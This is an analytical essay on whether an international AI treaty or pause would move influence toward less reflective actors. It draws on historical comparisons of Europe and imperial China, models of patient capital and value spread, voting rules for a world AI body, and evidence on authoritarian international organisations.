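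Dai and Christiano both estimated the danger, though neither derived his figures from data. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the value the future could have. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones.

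The guesses still help locate the disagreement, because they imply how much value people would give up by ending competition. Suppose the value people achieve equals *p*, the chance that human choice settles the outcome, times the share of value that survives bad deliberation. By Christiano's figures, about 85 per cent survives with competitive discipline and 80 per cent without it. Dai estimated a larger loss but not how much of it competition would prevent, so the figures in the second row are invented.

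| | Surviving share with competition | Surviving share without it | If *p* is 0.50 with competition, a pause breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guesses | 0.85 | 0.80 | *p* = 0.53 |
| An invented case in Dai's spirit | 0.70 | 0.40 | *p* = 0.88 |

In the first row, a treaty is worth having if it makes people even slightly more likely to stay in charge, but in the second it would have to make that nearly certain. The calculation leaves out the harm that competition does to people's values. Counting that harm would make a pause look better in both rows.

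Christiano thought the easy failures came mainly from the ability to lock in a poor view early, and less from bad reasoning. He therefore leaned towards "paternalistic" restrictions on some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. One example would be a rule against instructing AI systems to defend a doctrine for ever, whatever later generations think of it. He had also suggested, more generally, that such restrictions could be temporary, and that people could relax them once they had shown reasonably high competence. People usually associate this danger with totalitarianism, which Christiano considered a small minority of the risk. He found it unclear whether a totalitarian society or a global democracy would be more prone to early lock-in. If he is right, moving influence from autocrats to voters wouldn't by itself prevent it, because a majority can be just as eager to make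 its convictions permanent.

### Europe's rival states and imperial China

Dai's objection is partly a claim about history. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Edward Gibbon held that competition between Europe's states was good for learning. The best-known modern version of this claim comes from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. According to *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, early modern Europe consisted of units that competed fiercely, and this produced a market for ideas. The Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who exchanged letters and publications across borders, joined those units into a single intellectual community.

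China is the usual contrast. Joel Mokyr describes it as essentially unified since the rise of the Song dynasty in 960 (Conversations with Tyler, *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth (Ep. 282)*, 2026). He cites a count of the innovations in Joseph Needham's volumes on Chinese science and technology, with almost none dated after 1400. Some earlier achievements, such as the sophisticated clocks of the eleventh century, disappeared.

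The Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, also persecuted writers. In *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Xue and Koyama (2018) studied the "literary inquisitions" of 1660 to 1788, in which officials pursued people suspected of subversive attitudes. By comparing changes over time in affected and unaffected prefectures, they estimated that exposure to the inquisitions reduced the number of local charities by 38 per cent in an average prefecture. Using a similar method in *The Literary Inquisition*, Koyama and Xue (2015) found that the persecution of scholar-officials led fewer people to sit the civil service examinations. Fear evidently drove educated people out of public life, and a society's reflection depends on people like them.

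It is less clear that the lack of rival states caused the fear. ChinaFile's *Un-Chinese Activities* describes the dynasty as still insecure when the Yongzheng emperor took the throne in the 1720s. The Manchu rulers were outsiders who had conquered China, and they believed that millions of their subjects longed for a Chinese dynasty. This fits Christiano's suggestion, that insecurity drives backsliding, at least as well as it fits Dai's account. But a unified empire did make the persecution harder to escape, because a Chinese scholar could not move to the next kingdom as a European one could.

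The timing is also a problem for the argument. China built its great clocks after unification, and on Mokyr's own dates the stagnation began more than four centuries after 960. One could reply that Song China faced more competition than the later empire, since it had dangerous neighbours and the Mongols eventually conquered it. But Mokyr's newer work attributes the difference between Europe and China to how people cooperated. Medieval Europeans increasingly worked with people they weren't related to, in universities, guilds, monasteries and self-governing cities, while the Chinese organised themselves through extended families. If those institutions explain most of the difference, rivalry between governments matters less than Dai's argument requires.

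Other historians dispute that China failed in a way that needs explaining. Benjamin Elman's *On Their Own Terms*, a history of science in China from 1550 to 1900, sets aside Needham's question of why China did not develop modern science and describes centuries of achievement. Chinese scholars took an active interest in European science from the sixteenth century onwards. Under the Qing, classicists made proof and verification central to their study of the ancient texts, and their methods weakened the authority of the canon they had hoped to restore. They were reflecting on their society's most important beliefs even though they lived in a single empire under a repressive government. Kenneth Pomeranz and Jack Goldstone have argued that Chinese living standards were comparable to Europe's as late as 1750. Mokyr doubts the measurements and gives more weight to the technological gap, which he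 thinks opened at the Renaissance.

Even if Mokyr is right about technology, a society can be inventive without being reflective about what it wants. He insists that the Chinese system was not inferior. The Chinese wanted stability and internal peace above all, and in many ways got them, while Europeans wanted progress and growth. This difference doesn't show that the Europeans had thought harder about their aims. The British naval victory over China in the First Opium War, around 1840, showed which society was stronger, but not which had better reasons for its way of life.

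China's later borrowing from the West also suggests that competition spreads some good habits much better than others. According to Mokyr, intellectual property was an alien idea in China until 30 or 40 years ago, and the number of Chinese patents has since risen sharply. Self-government has not taken hold in the same way at Chinese universities, which politicians still run. A country trying to catch up has an obvious use for patents but much less use for institutions that let scholars contradict the government, though these institutions probably do more for reflection.

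Rivalry can also lead to war. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, credits it with helping science, and mentions the burst of American effort that followed Sputnik. But he calls it a "knife-edge problem" because the same fragmentation led to the outbreak of the First World War in August 1914. Between 1500 and 2000, Europe had only 60 or 70 years without a conflict that killed more than a thousand people a year. Societies could survive those conflicts, but they might not recover from even one involving weapons or AI systems that can end human control altogether.

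Mokyr's conditions for innovation are rewards for original thinkers, no threats against them, a market for ideas that nobody dominates, freedom of movement, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. Military rivalry is not on the list. Separate states make most of these conditions easier to secure, but the states don't need to be racing each other. A treaty that limited AI and left borders open to dissidents would keep much of what helped innovation in Europe, whereas a single world state might not.

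### The length of a pause and the competition that remains

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has turned a worry like Dai's into a general theory. He uses *cultural drift* to mean changes in norms that no longer help a society survive. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultures stay healthy only while there are many of them and the failing ones die out. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours quickly replaced any that went wrong. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, and peace and wealth keep almost every culture alive. He writes that reviving poverty, war and disease might help, though at "obviously severe costs".

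Hanson measures success by survival, however, and a reflective society might want other things. He thinks more leisure and democracy and less war may be signs of the drift. He answers that a way of life has to last to achieve anything. This is a fair objection to a society whose reflection leads to its extinction, but it is weak against one that merely grows more slowly. He also doesn't treat coordination as simply harmful. *Dangers of Competent Governance* warns that stronger governments would reduce competition and could let cultures decay faster, yet he can't think of a more promising cure for drift than better governance directed at the problem.

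Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, is much more hostile to the long reflection. He cites proposals for it to last from centuries to millions of years. He argues that ordinary life produces changes within decades that are impractical to reverse, so preventing all such change for centuries would take something like a world government. He adds that people might grow so used to the static world that they never end the reflection.

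In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a similar difficulty about growth. At 3 per cent a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a 200-year reflection meant to prepare for such change would first have to block it. Alternatively, they suggest, the long reflection is already under way, because liberal societies have debated and revised their values through elections and markets for centuries. In that case, they can't see what new process its supporters want. One possible answer is that existing debate may be too slow for AI, and that elections and markets do nothing to stop a government or company from taking an irreversible step before the debate is over.

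Their position is closer to Christiano's than it looks. He hoped to keep some of the discipline of competition without its worst harms, and thought it much better for states to compete at being good places to live than to fight wars. A treaty on AI could allow that kind of competition to continue. Political parties would still lose elections, companies would still go bankrupt, and people could still leave countries that treated them badly. This would answer part of Dai's objection, though elections and markets also reward persuasion, which Christiano never found a way to make safe.

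The objections are also much weaker against a short pause than a long one. If a movement like the Cultural Revolution had a half per cent chance each year of seizing control of the pause (an invented figure), the risk would be about 5 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over two hundred. At 3 per cent annual growth, the economy would be only about a third larger after ten years. But ten years may be too short to settle much. Christiano imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, before people began to settle space, but then conceded that this might not be realistic.

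## How influence shifts from wealth to votes

A treaty that gives people time to think also changes who influences the outcome. An AI company might need permission from a body whose seats go to people who govern states, and the company could not earn a seat by saving money or building better systems. If the people who lose influence this way had thought harder about the long-term future than the people who gain it, this shift by itself lowers the chance that reflective deliberation shapes the outcome.

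The argument works only if three things are true: without coordination, influence flows towards unusually reflective people; a treaty would take influence away from them; and the actors who received it would reflect less. People can easily favour coordination without considering these conditions. Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, a reply to a wealthy donor, listed improved political coordination, economic growth and education among the general capacities that would help humanity handle new technology, but did not discuss who would gain influence from better coordination.

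### Why patient people might inherit the future

Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) compares two ways the future could turn out well. In one, people want good lives for themselves, bargain with one another, and so create a good world to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to improve the world. The second depends on altruists having influence, and Christiano gives a reason to expect that they will.

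Part of Christiano's reason is the argument Assadi reports, that unselfish people can compete as hard as anyone while they have to. Christiano thought competition had favoured selfishness in the past only because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them selfish drives instead. Among actors that can plan, selection rewards patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about later generations may have more children. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years use their political influence to shape that future instead of to win today.

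The example from government weakens the case against coordination because it implies that patience is an advantage in politics as well as in markets. If so, patient people could regain through politics some of the influence they lost under a treaty.

Patient people also aren't necessarily reflective. Christiano connected patience to reflection by guessing that, apart from their near-term interests, people's present-day values look much like their stated moral views, which he expected to support further reflection. He based this guess mostly on academics and intellectuals, who he admitted may be unrepresentative.

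How fast patience pays depends on the gap between growth rates. Suppose capital earns 5 per cent a year. A patient group reinvests all of it, while everyone else spends a fifth of the return, so the group's wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and everyone else's at 4 per cent. If the group starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, then with continuous compounding its share *x* after *t* years is given by

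$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{1}{99}\,e^{(g_1 - g_2)t}$$

where *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the two growth rates. The group owns half of everything when *t* = ln 99 / (*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>), which is 4.6 / 0.01, or about 460 years. If AI raised the return on capital to 50 per cent and nobody changed their habits, the rates would be 50 and 40 per cent, and the group would need only about 46 years.

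| Years | Group's share at 5% against 4% | Group's share at 50% against 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.7% | more than 99% |

These figures suggest that a short treaty would do little harm to patient savers. Even if it froze their share for ten years, they would lose a tenth of a percentage point at ordinary growth rates and less than two points at the faster ones. A treaty lasting fifty years of rapid growth would harm them much more. The table also shows that the savers would still own very little after ten or fifteen years. If a race settles the future by then, a treaty can't take much from them.

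### How AI could make fortunes last

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, noted that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. He attributed this mainly to people being the world's most important resource, and to the inability of today's capital owners to control the next generation. He then imagined machines working so cheaply that human wages fall below subsistence, and thought that everything that now erodes fortunes might stop doing so.

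| What wears down a share of wealth today | What could happen with cheap machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Each generation forms its own values | Owners choose the values of the machines they build |
| Most income goes to workers, so 1% of capital earns about 0.3% of world product | The owner of 1% of capital also owns 1% of the machine workers and collects what they earn |
| Governments tax or confiscate large incomes | Machines gain political representation, and those that share the owner's values resist redistribution |
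| Owners die, and their heirs and managers have other aims | A machine manager with the owner's exact values serves indefinitely |

Christiano called this plausible but "very far from certain", and stressed that he was predicting it, not recommending it. If he is right, the distribution of capital shortly after human-level AI arrives could last for a very long time. He was most troubled by the possibility that much of that capital would pass to machines with alien values.

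This makes the timing of a treaty important. An agreement that spreads the ownership of AI before that moment could change the distribution permanently, but the same agreement twenty years later might face owners who no longer need anyone's cooperation. It also means that who the first owners are matters more than how much anyone saves later. In the savings example, patient people have decades to overtake everyone else, but once nearly everyone with capital is patient, each group keeps the share it already has.

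The political row in the table also makes the distinction between wealth and votes less clear. If machines could vote, their owners could turn money into votes by building more machines, so moving decisions from markets to elections would no longer take influence away from the rich.

### Fanatics, founders and the state

In the most detailed reply to the 2013 essay, *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) pointed out that fanatics care about the distant future too. Religious extremists, Maoists and ethnic supremacists all have a plan for the world and will make sacrifices for it.

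In his model, values spread through a population, and a group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than the average. If altruists who plan for the long term start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5, against 1 for people who live for the present, they make up about 60 per cent of the population after ten periods, which might be years or decades. If there is also a fanatical movement that starts at 0.2 per cent but spreads at 1.8, it overtakes the altruists in the sixth period. The altruists' share peaks at just over 20 per cent and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

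Crawford thought it rather implausible that one fanatical movement would keep such a lead permanently, and another of his examples supports Christiano's view. Ten fanatical movements start with 9.5 per cent each and take turns surging, with one spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. The altruists start with 5 per cent and spread at a steady 1.5. They can end up outnumbering the fanatics, even though some fanatical movement is always growing faster than they are. A movement that grows in a panic and shrinks afterwards therefore loses to one that grows steadily, unless it can make its gains permanent during the panic.

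Crawford thinks fanatics do best when people are frightened, uncertain and in need of a group to belong to. A hostile race between great powers would make many people feel this way. Without a treaty, patient altruists may therefore have worse prospects than a calculation based on peacetime investment implies.

Reflective people may also fail to use the influence they have. They know that much is at stake, that they can't predict the effects of drastic action well, and that they might later change their minds about their values. Crawford argues that this makes them hesitate where others act. His example is Donald Trump, whose aims he describes as probably short-term, but whose withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could still have had large long-term effects.

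Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, described a similar problem for whole societies. If the people pursuing fast technological breakthroughs kept going while everyone else slowed down to think, careful people would be less likely to win the race. He called this "selective reflectiveness" and wanted all parties in all countries to slow down together. His worry implies the opposite of the wealth argument, that a race takes influence away from reflective people and coordination could protect their influence.

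One reader of the 2013 essay asked why people would manage to build machines with stable, altruistic values before competition changed those values, and observed that many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs made of loosely connected rules of thumb. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He still expected people to build such machines in time, but put the probability between 50 and 90 per cent.

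The owners of AI companies don't closely resemble his patient savers in any case. A founder can become rich by moving quickly, persuading investors or being lucky, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues a team improves its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AGI and World Government* in 2026. In it, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it turned into a world government. They argue that a private company's AGI would by default be controlled by the chief executive or through the company's governance. An executive who outwitted the board, colluded with it or ignored it would become close to a dictator. If the board kept the executive in check, the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction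 of society, would have control.

However, they think a private company is the kind of project least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's home government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over when it becomes too powerful. The US executive order that took a leading model off the world market in June 2026 suggests that the US government is prepared to use such powers.

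The possibility that governments will take control of the most powerful AI anyway undermines the argument about wealth more than doubts about investors' character do. If they do take control, the alternative to a treaty is one or two governments deciding. A treaty would then mainly move influence from those governments to others, and thoughtful investors would have little influence to lose. Coordination would reduce the influence of reflection only if the governments that gained a say were less reflective than those of the US and China.

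### What money can do that votes cannot

Shifting influence from wealth to votes can matter even when the same people hold the same share of it. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the world's resources can spend them on projects that everyone else considers pointless, but someone with 1 per cent of the votes in an assembly that decides by simple majority usually gets nothing. Christiano suspected that altruistic aims would produce most of the future's value, as he judged it, even if altruists controlled only 1 per cent of the resources. If he was right, turning that small share of wealth into an equal share of votes could destroy most of that value, even if nobody became less reflective.

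Small groups can reduce the loss by bargaining. They can give up their vote on issues that hardly concern them in return for support on the one that does, and a small party that holds the balance of power often gets more than its share. The scope of the treaty matters even more. An agreement that only caps computing power leaves people free to spend the rest of their money as they like, but if a body decides how to use all of space, or which values a single superintelligence should have, minorities get only what they can win in the vote.

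Wealth can also keep its influence inside international organisations. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, compares bodies that give larger financial contributors more votes with more democratic ones. At the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which are in the first group, about 70 per cent of funds go to countries aligned with the G7 group of rich democracies. The paper finds no evidence that United Nations funds favour aligned countries. An AI council that allocated votes as the World Bank does would thus leave the richest states with much of their current influence. It would help private investors less, since governments would hold the votes.

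Once states have divided up the votes, the division tends to last. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* describes how the BRICS countries, a group of emerging powers, have demanded a larger say in major international organisations. Change has been slow, because one country's gain in influence is typically another's loss. The savings example therefore doesn't carry over to such a body. After fifty years, a thoughtful country that has prospered may still have only the votes it started with, and so may an aggressive one. Most of the composition effect would come from the founding negotiations.

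### Who would hold the votes

The rule for counting votes can matter as much as the decision to coordinate. Rounded figures for the three countries with the most people give an idea of the range:

| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote (193 UN members) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One person, one vote | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Votes in proportion to GDP, at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 4% |

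Measured by AI computing power, the United States' share would be even larger, because American companies run most of the world's biggest AI data centres.

China is an autocracy by any usual standard. It would hold about a sixth of the votes in a world assembly that allocated them by population or GDP, but only half a per cent if each country had one vote. India is harder to classify. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that grades political regimes, reclassified it as an "electoral autocracy" in 2021, while others still consider it a democracy. Counting India as an autocracy raises the autocracies' total by 18 percentage points if votes are allocated by population, by about 4 points if by GDP, and by only half a point if each country has one vote. Any estimate of autocracies' share of a world assembly depends heavily on such judgements.

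Forethought objects to equal votes for countries because they would give small countries arbitrary and undemocratic amounts of power. It estimates that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. That count of countries looks too high. The United States has about 340 million people, so a country would need fewer than 3.4 million to reach that ratio, and only about 60 UN members are that small. Even so, those 60 or so countries would have nearly a third of the votes with less than 1 per cent of the world's people.

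It is less clear that this distortion would favour unreflective governments. The small countries that would gain include democracies such as Iceland, Barbados and Luxembourg. After India, China would lose the most in votes per person. Giving each country an equal vote is hard to defend as fair, but someone who mainly fears the influence of large autocracies might prefer it to giving each person an equal vote. Even with few votes, though, an autocracy can still find allies or block a consensus.

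Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, with voting weights fixed in advance so that no country can gain control by rapidly increasing its population. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. A ruler who doesn't depend on workers and soldiers no longer has to keep any of them content. Forethought therefore wants several governments in the project, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. That protection would be weakest if AI made all of them more autocratic at once.

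### Regime type and surveys as measures of reflection

Forethought also supports its preference for democracies with a survey of citizens in 24 countries. It reports that 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to take part in a joint AGI project. Forethought concludes that governing AI by global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule.

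The gap is large, but the overall figure depends on whether the average counts every person or every country equally. Counting every person equally lets a few populous countries largely determine the result. The 31 per cent is still not very reassuring, since nearly a third of people in the likely member countries approved of one of these forms of rule. A coalition of those countries would reduce the danger of a popular vote for a strongman but not remove it.

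These answers are a poor guide to reflection because the survey measures people's conclusions, not how they reached them or whether they would change them. Someone who has watched a corrupt parliament fail for years to provide clean water may approve of a strong leader after careful thought, while someone else may support democracy because everyone around him does, without ever having considered an objection. Ministers and diplomats, rather than citizens, would also usually decide what an AI council does, and their habits of thought may differ a great deal from those of the people they represent.

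Regime type has similar problems. Leaders who face an election next year may give little thought to the next century, while a ruling party that expects to govern for decades may plan much further ahead. But planning ahead doesn't require reflection, and a party can pursue an aim for decades without letting anyone question it.

The type of regime still matters. People find their mistakes partly by arguing with others, so a government that imprisons its critics loses one of the main means of correcting itself. The Qing inquisitions, for example, drove educated people away from the examinations and public life. Regime type is therefore decent evidence about one ingredient of reflection, the freedom to object, and weak evidence about the others.

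To judge whether coordination moves influence towards less reflective actors, we need to know how reflective governments are and how reflective the people who hold influence now are, including the executives and large shareholders of AI companies. Regime classes and surveys of citizens don't measure the reflectiveness of this second group. Better evidence would be whether a company or government lets its staff object without punishing them, gives reasons that outsiders can test, and has ever reversed an important policy because somebody persuaded it. Some companies would probably do better on this test than some democracies, and some would do worse than some autocracies.

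### What wider representation adds

Bringing in more people can also improve reflection. Each group knows things and notices harms that others miss, so a decision that has to survive more objections is likely to contain fewer mistakes. A transfer of influence that looks bad when one scores each new member separately may still improve the discussion as a whole. The formula above leaves this out unless one counts it as a gain in every member's own reflection.

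Forethought accepts that more moral diversity is better but thinks most of the gain comes well before everyone is represented. Moving from a single ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally would have no vote in either case, because they are animals, digital minds or people who do not yet exist.

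This arithmetic depends on each tenfold increase being worth about the same. That is doubtful, since people who share a language, a religion and a school system also share many moral assumptions. A debate may gain almost nothing from the ten-thousandth voter in a city but change when the first participant from an unfamiliar tradition joins. If the number of traditions matters more than the number of people, a coalition of rich democracies could leave out many of them even though it represented hundreds of millions of people. Going from one ruler to a coalition would still be the more important step, if only because a coalition can remove leaders who turn out badly.

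Legitimacy is a more practical reason to include people. Forethought considers governments far more legitimate holders of political power than companies, and it wants many governments and people to have a stake in a project that might rule everyone. It also warns that excluded countries might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Any of these would restart the race. Excluding unreflective governments could therefore leave the remaining members with less time to reflect, and having a more reflective group might not make up for that. Forethought suggests giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

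Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively argues that a wide distribution of power also allows more gains from trade, because people can pool their resources for things they all value.

The 2013 essay contains a reason not to worry too much about the shift to votes. Christiano expected that, with successful bargaining, a mixture of everyone's long-term interests would be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. Losing nine-tenths of the value would be a large loss compared with a future that followed his values entirely, but nobody is offering that future, so a treaty would not prevent it. The realistic alternatives to a world vote are a few companies or governments with values of their own, and he gave no reason to think those values would be closer to his than the mixture would be.

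Tomasik came nearest to weighing the two effects against each other. He imagined the United States slowing its technology while China did not. He thought China at the time cared less about animal welfare and had a more authoritarian government, so it could be slightly worse for China to control the future. But he guessed that this difference mattered very little compared with the harm that faster technology could do to the whole planet, and he expected that China could reach American levels of humane concern within a few decades. That is much longer than the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model of a race. If AI settles who is in charge before then, the difference he considered small could become permanent.

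## How authoritarian governments gain or lose in international bodies

Besides votes, a treaty can give a government the chance to demand something from other countries in return for signing, use the negotiations to get around its own parliament, or use its membership to hold on to power at home. People who say that coordination strengthens authoritarian governments often have several of these gains in mind at once. But some go to any state with advanced technology, whether or not it is a dictatorship, and some go to the leaders of democracies.

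### The price of consent

A ban on dangerous AI fails if even one state that can build the technology stays out, so every capable state can demand something for joining. Suppose a ban is worth 100 units to everyone else and joining would leave the last holdout 20 units worse off. Any compensation between 20 and 100 units leaves both sides better off, and a patient holdout may get close to 100. If the ban needs two such states, each can demand most of the 100, and the ban may fail because their demands add up to more than 100.

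A state's power to demand concessions for joining an AI treaty comes from what it could build, and has little to do with its form of government. The United States could probably demand the most today. The Netherlands could demand a good deal for joining a limit on chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. A poor dictatorship without data centres has little to bargain with, unless the treaty's rules require its vote.

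Democracies hold out too. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and failed to win over the United States without weighted voting. In 1994 other governments rewrote the mining rules to meet American objections and guaranteed the world's largest economy a seat on the authority's council. The US Senate has still not approved the treaty, so a country can win concessions by holding out and still not join.

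The kind of concession a holdout government receives matters as much as its size. Money, chips or an end to sanctions make a government richer, but a permanent veto gives it a say in every later decision. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on a veto in the UN Security Council, and Russia still has the Soviet one. For the composition effect, giving an authoritarian government money would be much better than giving it seats.

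A ban also reduces such a government's chance of gaining sole control. To use invented figures, if China had a 30 per cent chance of winning a race that left the winner in sole control, a treaty that gave it a fifth of the influence would reduce its expected share from 30 to 20 per cent. No available option leaves China without influence, although people who object to a Chinese seat on an AI council often compare it with a world in which China has none.

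### Negotiators and parliaments

Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, argued in *Why the European Community Strengthens the State* (1994) that international cooperation gives national leaders more power over everyone else at home. He described four advantages. Leaders choose which subjects to negotiate. They cast their country's vote abroad, after which parliament can often only accept or reject the whole agreement. They know better than anyone at home what the other governments would have agreed to. And they can defend an unpopular policy by saying that cooperation requires it.

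If Britain secures the Manchester Compact before passing its own AI law, ministers could tell MPs that changing the main principles would break a promise to the rest of the G20.

Leaders gain most from this mechanism where parliaments and courts had real power to lose, so the danger is that democracies start to make decisions more like autocracies. Xi Jinping doesn't need a treaty to get around China's legislature. The mechanism doesn't directly move influence from democracies to autocracies. In the formula, every state could keep its share of influence while *r* fell in the democratic ones, because ministers would hear fewer objections before they acted.

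There are two reasons to discount the danger in the case of AI. First, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, pointed out in 1960 that negotiators can get better terms when their power to make concessions is limited. An American president can credibly say that the Senate will reject a bad deal, because it must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. A dictator can't easily say the same about a legislature he controls. Second, legislatures already have little say over advanced AI, since the American reviews of new models that Görgen describes grew out of an executive order. A treaty that needed ratification would give the Senate more influence than it has now, though an informal understanding between presidents would not.

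### Leaders who want power for its own sake

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, two researchers concerned with preventing extreme suffering, describe a different kind of selection, which favors malevolent people. They define these as people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism or sadism, and their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people are unusually likely to seek power and that some of their traits, such as ruthlessness and skill at manipulation, help them get it. A person like this would also hardly reflect at all, since hearing objections is useful to him only for identifying his opponents.

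If coordination creates a new and very powerful office, these people have one more post to compete for. The risk depends on how many people share the office. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent in this sense, that they pursue top posts ten times as often as others, and that nobody can spot them. They would then fill about 9 per cent of top posts, so a single world ruler would have about a 9 per cent chance of being malevolent. A council of ten would have a 62 per cent chance of including at least one malevolent member, but less than one chance in 10,000 of having a malevolent majority.

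The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that countries choose their members independently, and a ruler of this kind can bribe or threaten the others. The comparison still favours a council over a single office. It is also not an argument against coordination itself, because a race gives the same people a chance to control AI by running a company or a country. A treaty makes things worse only if it creates a more powerful post than would otherwise exist, and a secretariat that collects accident reports is unlikely to attract people who want that kind of power.

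### How membership keeps autocrats in office

There is much better evidence on what ordinary international organisations do for dictators. For *The Dictators' Club* (2025), Maria Debre, a political scientist at Zeppelin University in Germany, assembled data on 72 regional organisations between 1945 and 2020. She classed an organisation as a dictators' club if its members' average score on a democracy index was low. She then examined how long 119 autocratic regimes stayed in power, all of which had belonged to at least one of the 72 organisations.

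Autocratic regimes in more autocratic international organisations tend to survive longer. Membership seems to help rulers against protesters and opposition movements but not against military coups, possibly because a coup is less likely to spread to neighbouring countries. If so, fellow members have less reason to help prevent one.

Haggard and Cottiero (2021) chart the growth of authoritarian regional organisations since the Second World War and trace their influence through election monitoring, peacekeeping and development assistance. For example, a friendly team of observers can approve an election that other observers would condemn. *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism* adds that most regional organisations founded by autocrats have an official programme of economic integration, modelled mainly on the European Union. This makes the organisations look respectable, so members can help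 one another's governments with less criticism than they would attract by acting alone.

Maastricht University's *Maria Debre publishes article in Democratization* describes Debre's case studies of Zimbabwe, China and Bahrain. Bahrain is the clearest example of how an international body can help an authoritarian government. When protesters demanded political reform there in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces in the name of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies, and the council promised Bahrain $10 billion in aid.

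Autocrats also learn from one another. *Developing best practices against terrorists who protest* compares how five organisations, including the Arab League and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, responded to popular uprisings in the Arab world and the former Soviet Union. Officials used these organisations to exchange strategies and refine their methods of repression. Reflective deliberation also involves learning, but these officials were learning how to achieve a fixed aim, and there is no sign that any of them asked whether the protesters had a point.

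The Shanghai organisation is also one of the main examples in *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020) by Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago. He uses the phrase for legal rules and practices that extend the survival and reach of authoritarian rule. The organisation's members have promised to cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", and they apply these words so broadly that a government can have a peaceful opponent arrested abroad. Ginsburg also found that democracies have historically used international law more than autocracies have, both in concluding treaties and in going to court. He therefore describes a change at the margin rather than a system that autocrats have already taken over.

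It is hard to tell how much of the link between membership and survival is causal. Secure dictators may be better at building organisations, which would make membership look more useful than it is, while insecure ones may be keener to join, which would make it look less useful. Debre's measure of autocratic membership may also partly reflect geography, because a dictator surrounded by other dictators faces less outside pressure whether or not they form an organisation.

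For AI, this effect would matter mostly over long periods. Suppose, using invented rates, that an autocratic regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, and that membership in a club reduces this to 4 per cent. Its chance of surviving a ten-year pause rises from 60 to 66 per cent, and its chance of surviving fifty years rises from 8 to 13 per cent. A short treaty would do little to keep most dictators in power, even if it helped them as much as a real club does.

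In an essay for Democracy Without Borders, Debre calls the clubs contested spaces where reform-minded members of the elite may find openings for change. Debre also recommends that democracies build coalitions of their own.

### Whether democratic members change the others

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the political scientist Jon Pevehouse. *Democracy from the Outside-In?* (2002) studied regional organisations between 1950 and 1992 and measured how democratic each one's members were on average. Countries that belonged to more democratic organisations were more likely to become democracies. Pevehouse argues that fellow members can pressure a dictator and reassure soldiers and business owners that a new democratic government won't ruin them.

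Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen found a more limited benefit in 2015. In their study, international organisations helped new democracies become stable but did little to prevent a return to dictatorship. Haggard and Cottiero think the favourable findings might well reverse when an organisation's founders are authoritarian governments, because the benefits of cooperation would then go to autocrats and their supporters. Pevehouse's findings are therefore compatible with Debre's, since both found that an organisation tends to spread or protect the kind of government that most of its members have.

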